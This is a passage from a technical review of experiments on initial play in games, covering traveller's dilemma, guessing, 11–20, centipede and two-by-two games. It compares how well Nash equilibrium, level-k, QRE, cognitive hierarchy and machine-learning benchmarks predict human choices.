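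In a repeated version with claims from 80 to 200, which they had run earlier with Monica Capra and others, the effect was gradual. The equilibrium claim was 80 for every value of R, but average claims in the last three rounds were 195 for R = 5, 186 for R = 10, 119 for R = 20, 138 for R = 25, 85 for R = 50 and 81 for R = 80.

In matching pennies, Goeree and Holt changed only Row's payoff when Row plays Top and Column plays Left. Every other payoff was 40 or 80 cents, and 25 people played each role.

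| Row's payoff at Top, Left | Top, Nash | Top, observed | Left, Nash | Left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 cents | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 cents | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

When only Row's payoff changes, Nash equilibrium predicts Row's choices very badly but Column's fairly accurately. Goeree and Holt conclude that its success in the symmetric version of the game is a coincidence.

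The behavioural models get the direction right but have trouble with details. A level-1 Column player is indifferent between Left and Right, but most Column players chose the side that beats Row's tempting action, so they must have reasoned at least one step further. Logit QRE lets Column anticipate Row, but if both roles share the same λ, no value of λ makes it predict Top more than 85% of the time in the 320-cent version. Given how the other role played, Top was worth only 11 cents more than Bottom, while Right was worth 37 cents more than Left. With a single λ, Column should therefore have chosen the better action more often than Row did, but Row chose it more often. Of the 25 Row players, 24 chose Top, and the model predicts at most 21. A gap of so few people hardly refutes the model.

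Noisy introspection can come closer. With t = 4.1 and λ₀ = 0.05 for payoffs in cents, it predicts Top over 99% of the time and Left 22% of the time. Goeree and Holt had estimated that t from 37 other matrix games, but this λ₀ is a value that fits the data.

Four of the other pairs show how varied the changes were. The forecasts for the last two use backward induction, which means working out what a rational player would do at the last move and reasoning back from there.

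| Game | What changed | Treasure | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination: $1.80 each if both choose High, $0.90 each if both choose Low; Column also has a safe option | Row's payoff when Row chooses Low and Column plays safe, from nothing to $4.00 | 80% of pairs met on High | 32% met on High |
| Minimum effort: each player gets the lower of two efforts (110 to 170), less the cost of their own | Cost per unit of effort, from 0.1 to 0.9 | Efforts bunched at 170 | Efforts bunched at 110 |
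| Empty threat: the second player can punish the first at a cost to both | Cost to the punisher, from 40 cents to 2 cents | 88% of first players defied the threat | Pairs split evenly between giving in, defiance punished and defiance unpunished |
| Bargaining over $5, with one counter-offer | Sum left for the counter-offer, from $2.00 to $0.50 | Average demand $2.83, forecast $3.00 | Average demand $3.38, forecast $4.50 |

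In the minimum-effort game, any effort level is a Nash equilibrium if both players choose it, whether the cost of effort is high or low. The theory is therefore consistent with lower effort at the higher cost but cannot predict it.

Goeree and Holt considered simpler explanations, but neither dislike of unequal payoffs nor extreme caution fits all the results. Dislike of unequal payoffs could account for the punishments, and fairness matters in bargaining. But in the 320-cent matching pennies game, dislike of inequality should lead Row to play Bottom more than half the time, and 4% of Row players chose Bottom. An extremely cautious player, who maximises the worst-case payoff, would claim 180 in the traveller's dilemma even at the low penalty.

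Goeree and Holt tested for loss aversion with a game devised by the economist David Kreps, in which one of Column's four actions is not part of any equilibrium. Column can lose money with any of the other three actions but not with this one, and 68% of Column players chose it. When Goeree and Holt added $3 to every payoff, so that nobody could lose money, 64% still chose it. Raising the two players' payoffs at one of the equilibria to $3.50 and $4.00 cut the share to 16%.

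In most of these pairs, one payoff changes but the equilibrium does not, so an experimenter can attribute the change in behaviour to that payoff. Behaviour usually changes in the direction that noisy choice implies, with people moving away from equilibrium where doing so lowers their payoff only slightly. Readers can't estimate from the pairs how often Nash equilibrium fails, or by how much on average, because Goeree and Holt looked for one success and one failure of each kind. They also did not fit a single model to all the games, because they expected the best-fitting amount of noise to differ between games of such different complexity.

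Bargaining experiments show the danger of generalising from a few games, because the accuracy of the prediction depends on which version is tested. Across the literature, opening demands are lower than predicted when the predicted demand exceeds about 80% of the money, close to the prediction when it is between 50% and 75%, and higher than predicted when it is below half.

### Guessing games

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had 166 people, in ten groups of 15 to 18, each pick a number from 0 to 100. The person closest to p times the average won. If people reason in steps, changing p should change their choices, so she used three values of p. The winner of each round received 20 German marks, then about $13, and everyone got 5 marks for coming.

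| Multiplier p | People | Nash | Level-1 and level-2 guesses | Average in a cognitive hierarchy (τ = 1.5) | Observed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 48 | 0 | 25 and 12.5 | 26.7 | 27.1 |
| 2/3 | 67 | 0 | 33.3 and 22.2 | 33.5 | 36.7 |
| 4/3 | 51 | 0 or 100 | 66.7 and 88.9 | 70.7 | 60.1 |

These are first-round averages. When p was 1/2 or 2/3, nobody guessed 0 and only 6% guessed below 10. But most people avoided guesses that could not sensibly win, with only 10% guessing above 67 when p was 2/3.

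Nagel's model starts from 50 and multiplies by p at each level of reasoning. It therefore predicts where guesses should cluster without using the data, but not how many people will be in each cluster. Nagel drew an interval around each level and compared the number of guesses inside the intervals with the number in the gaps. For all three values of p, guesses were significantly more concentrated inside the intervals. When p was 1/2 or 2/3, almost half of the guesses were near level 1 or level 2. In every condition, only 6 to 10% were at level 3 or higher.

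The multiplier of 4/3 helps to rule out a rival account, in which people start from 100 and eliminate dominated guesses. With p = 4/3 no guess is dominated, and every step from 100 leads back to 100, so this account cannot explain why guesses clustered at other numbers.

Camerer and colleagues proposed τ = 1.5 nine years later, when they already had results from many guessing games, so the cognitive hierarchy averages in the table are not advance forecasts. Still, the same τ has to be used for all three multipliers. The predicted averages are within about three points of the observed ones for two multipliers, but more than ten points too high for p = 4/3.

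Stopping after two steps was reasonable. The winning guess over all the first rounds was about 13.5 for p = 1/2 and 25 for p = 2/3, both in Nagel's level-2 interval. Someone who worked out the equilibrium and guessed 0 would have done worse. Over four rounds, with the results on the blackboard after each, guesses moved towards an equilibrium in all three conditions, so Nash equilibrium fails here mainly as a prediction of initial play.

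### The 11–20 money request game

A guess of 22 may come from two steps of reasoning, or from a hunch that low numbers are good. Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, designed a game to make these steps easier to identify. Each of two players asks for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives it. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Asking for 20 is the obvious starting point, and each step lowers the request by one shekel. The first step leads to 19 even if level-0 players choose at random instead of asking for 20.

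In the game's symmetric Nash equilibrium, players randomise over requests from 15 to 20, and each of these requests earns 20 shekels on average. A request for 19 averages 20 only if the other player asks for 20 with probability 5%, since 19 + 0.05 × 20 = 20. A request for 18 averages 20 only if the other player asks for 19 with probability 10%, and the remaining probabilities follow in the same way. The participants were 108 economics students at Tel Aviv University who had not studied game theory.

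| Request | 11–14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5, level 0 asks for 20 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 42% | 33% | 22% |
| Observed | 13% | 1% | 6% | 32% | 30% | 12% | 6% |
| Average earnings against the observed choices | under 15 | 16.2 | 22.4 | 23.0 | 20.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |

Nash equilibrium predicts that half of all requests will be 15 or 16, but only 7% were. Another 74% were 19, 18 or 17, the choices that correspond to levels 1, 2 and 3. In written explanations collected afterwards, almost everyone who chose 19 or 18 described this kind of reasoning, as did 77% of those who chose 17.

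Arad and Rubinstein's results are good evidence that people reason in a few steps, but weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted how many players would make each request. Arad and Rubinstein fixed in advance which request belonged to which level, but they estimated the share of players at each level from the same 108 choices they were explaining. Their preferred version of the model puts 39% of strategic players at level 2 and 43% at level 3, and treats about a third of all choices as random. The cognitive hierarchy model fits best with an average level of 2.36. With the suggested default of 1.5, it predicts that 2% of players will ask for 17, which was the most common request. The mix of levels in one game is also a poor guide to the mix in another, since level 3 was common here but rare in Nagel's games.

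Arad and Rubinstein had expected a simpler game to produce deeper reasoning, and were struck by how rarely players reasoned beyond three steps. Players did not reason more deeply in a variant that made 20 a more attractive starting point. Lindner and Sutter's *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game* reports the same result, which also held when players repeated the game. Under time pressure, choices moved closer to the equilibrium, perhaps by coincidence.

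The last row of the table is hard to reconcile with quantal response. Asking for 16 earned more on average than asking for 18, yet five times as many people asked for 18. In a regular QRE, players choose better actions more often. With only 108 players, it is uncertain which of the two requests really earned more, but a model in which people stop after two or three steps of reasoning directly explains why so few asked for 16.

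### The centipede game

The games so far call for a single choice. In the centipede game, two players take turns, and each can end the game by taking the larger of two pots of money. McKelvey and Palfrey ran a version with 138 students from Caltech and Pasadena City College for *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992). *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), an article in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*, describes that version. The pots start at 40 cents and 10 cents. A player who passes doubles both pots and gives the other player the next move. If the players pass on all four moves, the player who moved first gets $6.40 and the other gets $1.60.

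At the last move, taking earns $3.20 and passing earns $1.60, so a selfish player takes. The player who moves just before can foresee this and does better to take $1.60 than to pass and be left with 80 cents. The same reasoning at each earlier move leads to the Nash forecast that the first player takes 40 cents immediately. Only one of the 138 participants took at every opportunity.

The next table shows the share of players who took the money at each move, among games that reached that move. Players met a new opponent in each game, and there were 281 games of each length. The observed shares and fitted QREs come from the corrected tables in McKelvey and Palfrey's (2015) erratum to *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, their analysis of these data. One share, at move 5, was misprinted and is recalculated here from the counts. The last column uses the λ fitted to the four-move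 game to predict play in the six-move game.

| Move | Four moves, observed | QRE, λ = 1.70 (fitted) | Six moves, observed | QRE, λ = 0.61 (fitted) | QRE, λ = 1.70 (carried over) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 25% | 1% | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 38% | 32% | 6% | 25% | 31% |
| 3 | 64% | 68% | 21% | 24% | 67% |
| 4 | 75% | 94% | 53% | 48% | 93% |
| 5 | – | – | 73% | 84% | over 99% |
| 6 | – | – | 85% | 98% | over 99% |

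In the four-move game, a first player who passed at both opportunities would have earned an average of $1.42 against the observed behaviour, compared with 40 cents for following the equilibrium.

McKelvey and Palfrey first explained the passing by altruism. If a few people pass out of generosity, a selfish player gains by imitating them for a while and taking later. This model matched the data well, so they tested it on a game in which generosity gives no reason to pass. The pots began equal, and each pass moved money from one to the other without increasing the total. Both selfish and generous players should take on the first move, yet over half of these games continued past it, so altruism could not be the whole explanation. In the quantal response model, people sometimes pass by mistake, and others pass because they hope to profit from such mistakes.

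QRE came later, and McKelvey and Palfrey fitted it to data they already had. It reproduces the rise in taking from move to move, which an equilibrium with purely random mistakes does not. When they fitted that alternative, the best version was all mistakes, equivalent to a coin toss at every move. Measured against the coin toss, the fitted QRE is about 70% complete in both games. Its clearest error is at the first move, where it predicts that about a quarter of players will take, but hardly anyone did. Assuming that 3 or 4% of players are altruists raises completeness to 86% in the four-move game and 92% in the six-move game. The constant-total experiment had shown that passing does not require altruism, but altruism still seems to help explain it where the pots grow.

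All of these scores come from the same data used to fit the parameters. A harder test is to fit λ to one length of game and use it to predict play in the other. When λ is fitted to the six-move game and used to predict the four-move game, completeness falls to about 42%. In the other direction, the forecast does worse than tossing a coin. The sums grow much larger in the six-move game, and with a λ fitted to small sums, the model predicts that players will almost never make large errors. For example, passing at the sixth move costs a player $6.40. With λ = 1.70, the model predicts that about one player in 50,000 will pass there, but four of the 26 who reached that move did.

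## Which model predicts best across many laboratory games

Noisy choice explains much of the centipede game and steps of reasoning explain much of the money request game, so single experiments can't rank the models. To rank them, a researcher has to score them all the same way on many games, with parameters set on other games. Hardly anyone had done this before Wright and Leyton-Brown. They checked all 1,805 citations of the papers that introduced the main models and found 24 relevant studies. Nine of these compared more than one behavioural model, but none of the nine included quantal level-k, and only three scored the models on new data.

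### The pooled comparison

Wright and Leyton-Brown took their 142 games from ten experiments, which each recorded between 400 and 2,992 choices. Every game had two players, and 108 of the games gave each player exactly three actions. They held out whole games in ten rounds of tenfold cross-validation, so they fitted each model 100 times. For Nash equilibrium, they used the modified version, which adds random errors.

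Their score is how many times more probable a model makes the held-out choices than uniform guessing does. The scores are enormous because each is a product over many choices. The cognitive hierarchy model, for instance, scored about 10^90. A held-out tenth of the data contains about 1,386 choices, so the model made a typical choice about 16% more probable than uniform guessing did. In a game with three actions, that is a rise from 33% to 39%.

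Quantal level-k predicted the pooled data best of the five established behavioural models. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy came next, with very close scores in most of the experiments, ahead of QRE and noisy introspection. Nash equilibrium with errors came last. A model's rank on the data used for fitting matched its rank on the held-out games only 45% of the time, and one version that Wright and Leyton-Brown tried fell from 5th to 14th.

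In most of the experiments, no other model did significantly better than quantal level-k. The exceptions were Stahl and Wilson's 1995 experiment, one by Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta, one by Cooper and Van Huyck, and Goeree and Holt's games. Nash equilibrium was the worst model in every experiment except the first two of these. Wright and Leyton-Brown had not expected it to do so well on the Stahl and Wilson data, and suggest that the participants, fourth- or fifth-year finance and accounting students, may have been unusual.

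Nash equilibrium also came close to quantal level-k in two more experiments, one of them Goeree and Holt's, when the best equilibrium of each game was chosen in hindsight. This is a weak success, because Goeree and Holt had picked half of their games, the "treasures", because equilibrium predicted them well, and half of their games in the pool have several equilibria to choose from. Even on the treasures, the average equilibrium predicted poorly. The fitted error rate also counts against Nash equilibrium, since uniform guessing makes up well over half of the best-fitting forecast.

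When the games were sorted by type instead of by experiment, quantal level-k again predicted best on most types, but not on games whose only equilibrium is in mixed strategies. It also predicted worse than QRE on 23 games that can be solved by two rounds of eliminating strictly dominated actions. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy predicted better than QRE on almost every type of game, yet QRE often predicted better than they did within single experiments. This difference remains unexplained, as Wright and Leyton-Brown looked for a link to the mix of game types in each experiment and found no simple one.

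### Noise and limited reasoning together

The models built on noise (QRE and noisy introspection) predicted significantly better than level-k and cognitive hierarchy in five of the experiments and significantly worse in about as many. The two kinds of model might describe the same behaviour in different ways. A cognitive hierarchy spreads some choices over inferior actions, because its level-0 players choose at random, and its predictions are often similar to those of QRE. If both kinds do describe the same behaviour, a model that combines noise with levels of reasoning should predict little better than a model with only one of them.

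It predicts much better. After the first comparison, Wright and Leyton-Brown tested 29 versions of quantal level-k, varying the highest level, the beliefs about lower levels and the number of separate precisions. The table shows five of these versions and the plain cognitive hierarchy. The last column converts each score into the gain in probability for a typical choice.

| Model | Parameters | Score | Gain per choice |
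|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy level-1 players and random players only | 2 | 10^87.4 | 16% |
| Cognitive hierarchy without noise | 1 | about 10^90 | 16% |
| Noisy level-k, Poisson levels, one λ | 2 | 10^106.9 | 19% |
| Quantal level-k | 5 | 10^108.7 | 20% |
| Quantal cognitive hierarchy, Poisson levels, one λ | 2 | 10^110.5 | 20% |
| Highest scorer: levels 0 to 3, one λ, free beliefs about others' λ | 7 | 10^113.5 | 21% |

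The likelihood that quantal cognitive hierarchy assigns to the data falls by about 20 powers of ten if its players stop making errors, and by about 23 if nobody reasons beyond the first step, so neither ingredient can replace the other. This is good evidence that both improve prediction, but weaker evidence that people think this way. Wright and Leyton-Brown believe that people do reason in steps, but they leave open whether errors that depend on the payoff lost describe human reasoning or are just a better approximation than errors that don't depend on it.

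An oddity in the fitted parameters of quantal level-k led to a simpler model, quantal cognitive hierarchy. Level-1 players had a precision of 0.16 (with payoffs in cents), but level-2 players believed it was only 0.05. Two steps of reasoning may be hard enough to distort people's view of others, or, as Stahl and Wilson thought, level-2 players may also be taking level-0 players into account. Quantal cognitive hierarchy assumes the second explanation. With two parameters instead of five, it predicted significantly better than quantal level-k.

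A few versions that were more flexible scored higher still, but their scores varied more from one division of the data to the next. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore recommend the two-parameter model and suggest λ = 0.20 and τ = 1.12 as a starting point. With that λ and payoffs in cents, a player above level 0 takes the better of two actions 73% of the time when it is worth 5 cents more, and 98% when it is worth 20 cents more.

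In Goeree and Holt's matching pennies game with the 320-cent prize, the model with the suggested parameter values predicts 84% Top and 35% Left. People chose Top 96% of the time and Left 16%, while Nash equilibrium predicts 50% and 12.5%. The model does far better than Nash equilibrium for Row but clearly worse for Column. The error for Column arises because the model places a third of Column players at level 0 and another 37% at level 1, and both groups split evenly between Left and Right. Goeree and Holt's data were in the pool used to estimate these parameter values, so this is not a test on new data. Wright and Leyton-Brown themselves advise fitting the parameters to each application where possible.

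### How many steps people take

Camerer and colleagues concluded that an average of 1.5 steps (τ = 1.5) fits data from many games. They offered this value as an "omnibus guess", but later writers have often cited it as an established finding. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2012), in *Behavioral Game Theoretic Models*, put τ between 0.51 and 0.59 with more than 99% probability. They used nine experiments and sampled 400 choices from each, so that large experiments would not dominate. When they added a tenth experiment and used every choice, the range became 0.70 to 0.76, although the introduction to their longer paper still gives the earlier range. Both ranges are narrow and they do not overlap, so the estimate depends much more on which data are used, and how they are weighted, than the stated uncertainty suggests.

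Most of the gap between the estimated τ and 1.5 probably arises because the model has no noise. Without noise, only level-0 players can make errors. Suppose that in a game with three actions, 16% of people take one that no higher level would choose. Level-0 players take each action a third of the time, so they must make up 48% of the population, which means τ = 0.73. With τ = 1.5, they make up 22%, and the model predicts that only 7% of people will take that action. The likelihood falls sharply when the model assigns a low probability to choices people make, so the best-fitting τ is lower. When players above level 0 can also make errors, as in quantal cognitive hierarchy, the estimate rises to 1.12 and the share of level-0 players falls to 33%.

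Wright and Leyton-Brown also considered whether three actions are too few for higher levels to show. They re-estimated τ on the four games with more than five actions per player and got an even lower value, 0.22, which implies that 80% of people are at level 0. This result is not conclusive, because people more often choose an action close to, but not exactly, the one a level predicts when there are many actions. The largest games in the pool have about 14,000 outcomes, the same size as the traveller's dilemma with 121 possible claims. When the penalty in that game was low, most people claimed 300, slightly more than a level-1 player would, and a model without noise can only count them as level 0.

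The best-fitting τ also depends on the game. To match the three average guesses in Nagel's experiment, τ has to be about 1.5 when the multiplier is 1/2, 1.1 when it is 2/3 and 0.7 when it is 4/3, even though the players were similar and the instructions nearly the same. In the pooled data, the estimates for single experiments were mostly below 1, but Stahl and Wilson's small experiment of 1994 gave 1.43. A τ of 1.5 can therefore summarise some guessing games fairly well but predict play in matrix games poorly. It also makes little sense to move a value of τ from one model to another, because the estimate reflects whatever noise the model leaves out.

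### Better descriptions of level-0 players

If a third or more of the population is at level 0, their behaviour matters, and it is hard to believe that they choose uniformly at random when some actions are plainly bad for everybody. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Level-0 Models for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, instead tried six simple rules that require no beliefs about the opponent. The last column applies each rule to the traveller's dilemma with a penalty of 5 cents.

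| Rule | Recommended action | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Best best case | Highest possible payoff | 299 |
| Best worst case | Highest guaranteed payoff | 180 |
| Fairness | Smallest possible gap between the players' payoffs | Any |
| Best symmetric outcome | Highest payoff if both players do the same | 300 |
| Least regret | Smallest possible loss from not having best responded | 290 to 300 |
| Largest total | Highest possible sum of both payoffs | 300 |

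A level-0 player's choice probabilities are then a weighted mixture of these recommendations and uniform choice. A rule that recommends every action, as fairness does here, drops out of the mixture for that game. Wright and Leyton-Brown put every combination of the six rules into quantal cognitive hierarchy and scored its predictions on held-out games. The combination of the first four rules predicted best. Adding either of the other two improved the fit to the training games but worsened the predictions, which is overfitting. Fairness received by far the most weight of the four rules, though uniform choice kept nearly half of the total weight.

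Wright and Leyton-Brown selected the four rules for quantal cognitive hierarchy alone, but the rules improved all three models they tried them in. Level-k and the plain cognitive hierarchy gained the most and nearly caught up with quantal cognitive hierarchy. So some of their apparent weakness in modelling reasoning came from what they assume about level-0 players. The gain is modest in absolute terms, since quantal cognitive hierarchy with uniform level-0 players makes a typical choice 20% more probable than guessing does, and no combination of the six rules raised that figure above about 22%.

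The rules alone cannot explain how play changes in the traveller's dilemma. None of the four recommendations changes when the penalty rises from 5 cents to 180, but most people's claims fall from 300 to 180. In the model, only higher-level players, who reason about their opponents and respond to the penalty, can produce that shift.

Wright and Leyton-Brown improved their predictions further with graded versions of the rules, in which an action with a slightly lower best case is slightly less attractive instead of being ignored. An automated search through 1,766 versions found nothing clearly better than the four rules combined with their graded counterparts. In 2025, d'Eon and colleagues still ranked GameNet, which learns its level-0 behaviour, among the best predictors.

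The model assigned more people to level 0 as the description of level-0 players became richer: 32% with uniform choice, 37% with the four rules and 58% with the graded versions added. Wright and Leyton-Brown take these estimates as strong evidence against the assumption, held by many economists, that level-0 players exist only in the imagination of level-1 players. The estimates show that simple rules predict many choices, but not that 58% of people ignore their opponents. Picking the action with the highest possible payoff is also a best response to an optimistic belief, as Wright and Leyton-Brown point out, so the same choice can come from a rule of thumb or from a step of reasoning.

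The improvement is probably somewhat overstated. Wright and Leyton-Brown thought of the symmetric rule by reflecting on well-known games such as the traveller's dilemma, which was in their data, and 91 of the 142 games are symmetric. They also chose the best combination of rules by its score on the held-out games, so those games are not an independent test of that combination.

### Players who differ in skill

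Quantal cognitive hierarchy gives everyone above level 0 the same precision. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, instead assumed that people differ in how carefully they respond to payoffs, and treated λ as a measure of skill. Each player draws a λ from a distribution and chooses by the logit rule. Two models then differ in what players believe about the skill of others.

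In heterogeneous QRE, everyone knows the true distribution of λ, so beliefs are correct on average, as in ordinary QRE. In truncated QRE, players assume that nobody's λ exceeds a limit, which rises with their own λ. Their beliefs about the relative numbers of each type below that limit are correct. A player with a λ near zero thinks that everyone else plays almost randomly, much as a level-1 player does, while a highly skilled player has nearly accurate beliefs. Rogers and colleagues defend the limit with evidence that people overrate their own relative skill. They also argue that people who could work out a more skilled player's choice would usually want to make the same choice.

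The cognitive hierarchy is an extreme case of truncated QRE in which λ takes only discrete values, players imagine only types below their own, and every type except the random one is perfectly precise. Each level then best responds to the true mixture of lower levels. QRE and the cognitive hierarchy therefore belong to one family, and a researcher can ask how much variation in skill and how much underestimation of others are needed to explain the data from each game.

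Rogers and colleagues ran new experiments with games chosen to tell the models apart, but the models fitted about equally well in most of them. The researchers found significant evidence that errors depend on payoffs and, in some games, that people differ in skill and underestimate others. However, they compared the models only on how well they fitted the data used to set their parameters.

The pooled comparison offers a partial check on new games, because Wright and Leyton-Brown tested hierarchies in which each level has its own precision, λ. With levels 0 to 3, separate precisions raised the score from 10^110.4 to 10^111.3 but added two parameters. A model with a single λ and two extra levels did just as well. Levels may well differ in precision, but allowing for this adds little to a forecast of how a whole population will play. It could matter more for predicting individuals, which none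 of these scores measure.

### What the pool of games can show

A ranking on pooled data holds for games like those in the pool, which researchers chose for their own purposes. Most are abstract tables of numbers with no story, selected to vary in how many equilibria they have and whether ruling out dominated actions solves them. Dale Stahl, who devised quantal level-k with Paul Wilson, was an author of five of the ten experiments, and those five supply 75 of the 142 games. His involvement might have favoured quantal level-k, the winning model. But Wright and Leyton-Brown found practically no relationship between how well a model did on an experiment and whether the experimenters had been studying that model, and quantal level-k lost on one of Stahl's data sets.

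The pool is also unbalanced, with two experiments contributing 43% of all the choices. A model's score depends heavily on which games are held out. In the 2019 study, the leading models scored between 10^110 and 10^130 on one random test set and between 10^150 and 10^180 on another. Part of that gap arises because more people played some games than others, but it still means that scores are comparable only between models tested on the same games. The repeated cross-validation in the main comparison averages over different sets of held-out games, though it cannot correct for kinds of game that are missing from the pool.

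Wright and Leyton-Brown had no data on games with three or more players. They expect similar results there, because earlier work suggests that people treat several opponents as if they were one. They also left out a well-known set of two-person guessing games, with 200 to 800 actions per player, because the calculations would have taken too long. Only four of the remaining games have more than five actions, so there is little evidence on how well the models predict bids, prices or other choices from a long scale.

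## How much predictable behaviour the models miss

Wright and Leyton-Brown's comparison ranks the models but doesn't show how much better a forecast could be. Their recommended model's 20% gain over uniform guessing might be nearly all the improvement possible from knowing the payoffs, or only a small part of it. A lookup table can show which is true, but only for games already in the data.

Researchers therefore use a flexible learning algorithm to approximate the best attainable forecast. They train it on the payoffs of many games and the choices people made in them, with little or no theory of how people choose, and then score its forecasts on other games. If it predicts better than a behavioural model, people's choices must contain a regularity that the model lacks. If it doesn't, the model may still be missing one, because an algorithm trained on too few games can predict worse than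 a simple theory. The algorithm's accuracy is thus only a lower limit on what is attainable, and completeness measured against it tends to be too high.

### Where level-1 reasoning fails

Fudenberg and Liang (2019), in *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*, tried to predict which action row players would take most often, which is easier than predicting the share of players who would take each action. They began with 86 symmetric laboratory games from Wright and Leyton-Brown's pool, each with three actions per player. Their algorithm picked the action that the most decision trees predicted. Each tree was a series of yes-or-no questions about properties that theorists had already named, such as whether an action is part of an equilibrium.

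Level-1 reasoning correctly predicted the most common action in 62 of the 86 games, or 72%. A cognitive hierarchy model with its best-fitting τ made the same predictions. The trees were right in 77% of the games. Fudenberg and Liang looked for a pattern in the 14 games where the trees were right and level-1 was wrong. In each, the most common action earned almost as much on average as the level-1 action against a random opponent, and its payoffs varied less. In one game, the level-1 action pays 20, 30 or 100, depending on what the opponent does, for an average of 50. Another action pays 40, 40 or 60, for an average of 46.7, and 65% of people chose it.

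Risk-averse people would behave like this, so Fudenberg and Liang added one parameter, α, and let a payoff of x count as x^α. At α = 0.625, the best value for the laboratory games, the two averages become 10.9 and 11.0, and the model predicts the safer action. This model, risk-averse level-1, was right in 79% of the games, slightly more than the trees that had led to it got right.

α may capture something other than risk aversion. As Fudenberg and Liang acknowledge, standard theory has trouble explaining any caution over stakes this small. In the game they present as typical, the riskier action pays 43, 91 or 11 and the safer one 47, 51 or 28, and the model predicts the safer one only if α is below about 0.45. The popular actions also had an attraction besides safety. Fudenberg and Liang's April 2019 working paper prints nine games in which a single tree succeeded and level-1 failed, and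 in all nine the popular action forms an equilibrium if both players choose it.

To test whether level-1 did well only because of the games experimenters had picked, Fudenberg and Liang generated 200 games with random payoffs and recruited players online. Level-1 did even better in these games. The change of players does not explain this, because level-1 was right in 68% of the laboratory games when online players played them. Random games are simpler. They have more dominated actions, and fewer of them have several equilibria.

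Random games were therefore poorly suited to finding failures. Fudenberg and Liang trained another set of trees to predict how often people would take the risk-averse level-1 action, and kept drawing games until they had 200 in which fewer than half of players were predicted to take it. Forty people then played each game. The table shows how often each forecast matched the most common action.

| Forecast | Laboratory (86) | Random (200) | Algorithm-generated (200) | All games (486) |
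|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Any pure Nash equilibrium | 42% | 57% | 43% | 49% |
| Pareto-dominant equilibrium | 38% | 55% | 65% | 56% |
| Level-1 | 72% | 87% | 36% | 63% |
| Risk-averse level-1 | 79% | about 90% | about 40% | 68% |
| Decision trees | 77% | 86% | 73% | 74% |
| Hybrid | 82% | – | – | 79% |

A Pareto-dominant equilibrium is one that both players prefer to every other equilibrium. A forecast based on it is a guess when no such equilibrium exists. The forecast did poorly in the laboratory games but well in the games designed to defeat level-1. In one of these, each player gets 90 if both choose the first action, 55 if both choose the second and 70 if both choose the third, and all three outcomes are equilibria. The second action is about two points better than any other against a random opponent, but 72% of players chose the first.

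For each game, Fudenberg and Liang's hybrid uses trees to estimate from the game's properties how likely each of the two theories is to be right, then picks the more likely one. In effect, it predicts risk-averse level-1 except in two kinds of game, where it predicts the Pareto-dominant equilibrium. In the first kind, the Pareto-dominant equilibrium includes the level-1 action. The second kind has both a symmetric equilibrium without the level-1 action and a single outcome that is best for both players. In the 116 games of the second kind, the Pareto-dominant equilibrium was right 72% of the time and risk-averse level-1 only 22%.

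At least one of the two theories was right in 445 of the 486 games, or 92%, so a better way of choosing between them could raise accuracy further. Some of that 92% is luck, since two different guesses among three actions will often include the right one. The 79% accuracy for all games also depends on which games were included, because Fudenberg and Liang designed 200 of them to make level-1 fail. In the laboratory games, the hybrid predicts two or three more games correctly than risk-averse level-1 does.

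A model's measured completeness depends as much on the choice of ceiling as on the choice of games. Level-1 is 58% complete in the laboratory games when the ceiling is a perfect score. But no forecaster could count on a perfect score, because each game has between 40 and 147 recorded choices and chance partly determines which action is most common. Two ceilings in the working paper that allow for this raise the figure to 63% and 68%. Fudenberg and Liang's survey gives 76% for predicting individual choices in the same games. In the random games, level-1 was 104% complete against a lookup table, which had too few choices per game to be a true ceiling.

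### Thousands of two-by-two games

A flexible algorithm needs data from far more than 86 games to predict as well as it can. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) generated 1,208 games with two actions per player and counted each from both players' sides, for a total of 2,416. Payoffs were whole numbers of points from 1 to 50, with each point worth one cent. They recruited 4,900 people in the United States through the online platform Prolific, and the 4,673 who finished made 93,460 decisions. Each participant played 20 different games, always shown as the row player, with a new opponent each time and no feedback. Participants received $2 plus their winnings from one randomly chosen game.

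The ceiling was a neural network that predicts the share of people who will choose the first row from a game's eight payoffs. Zhu and colleagues tested it and the behavioural models on games held out of the training data. They averaged two completeness figures, one based on squared error and the other on R², which measures how closely predictions rise and fall with the data. All the models in the table except Nash equilibrium include risk aversion. The scores for quantal response equilibrium come from Zhu and colleagues' 2024 preprint. The preprint's figures for the other models in the table match those in the published paper, except for Nash equilibrium, which is 24% in the preprint.

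| Model | Same parameters in every game | Parameters set by a network for each game |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% | – |
| Noisy level-1 | 82% | 91% |
| Noisy level-2, with a separate belief about others' noise | 86% | 96% |
| QRE, with a separate belief about others' noise | 86% | 95% |
| Mixture of levels 0 to 3 | – | 97% |

The 22% overstates how well Nash equilibrium predicts play, because that score uses only R². Its squared error was 0.163, much worse than the 0.088 from predicting a 50/50 split. Equilibrium usually puts all its probability on one action, so its squared error is large when people divide between the two.

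With fixed parameters, a model with one noisy step of reasoning closes more than four fifths of the gap between random guessing and the neural network's predictions. Level-2 and quantal response equilibrium (QRE) predict equally well once players can misjudge how noisy others are, so even 93,460 decisions are not enough to tell whether people reason in steps or play a noisy equilibrium. In the level-2 model, players' own precision averaged 9.28, while the precision they attributed to opponents averaged 1.09. Stahl and Wilson had found the same pattern with their quantal level-k model in a much smaller set of games.

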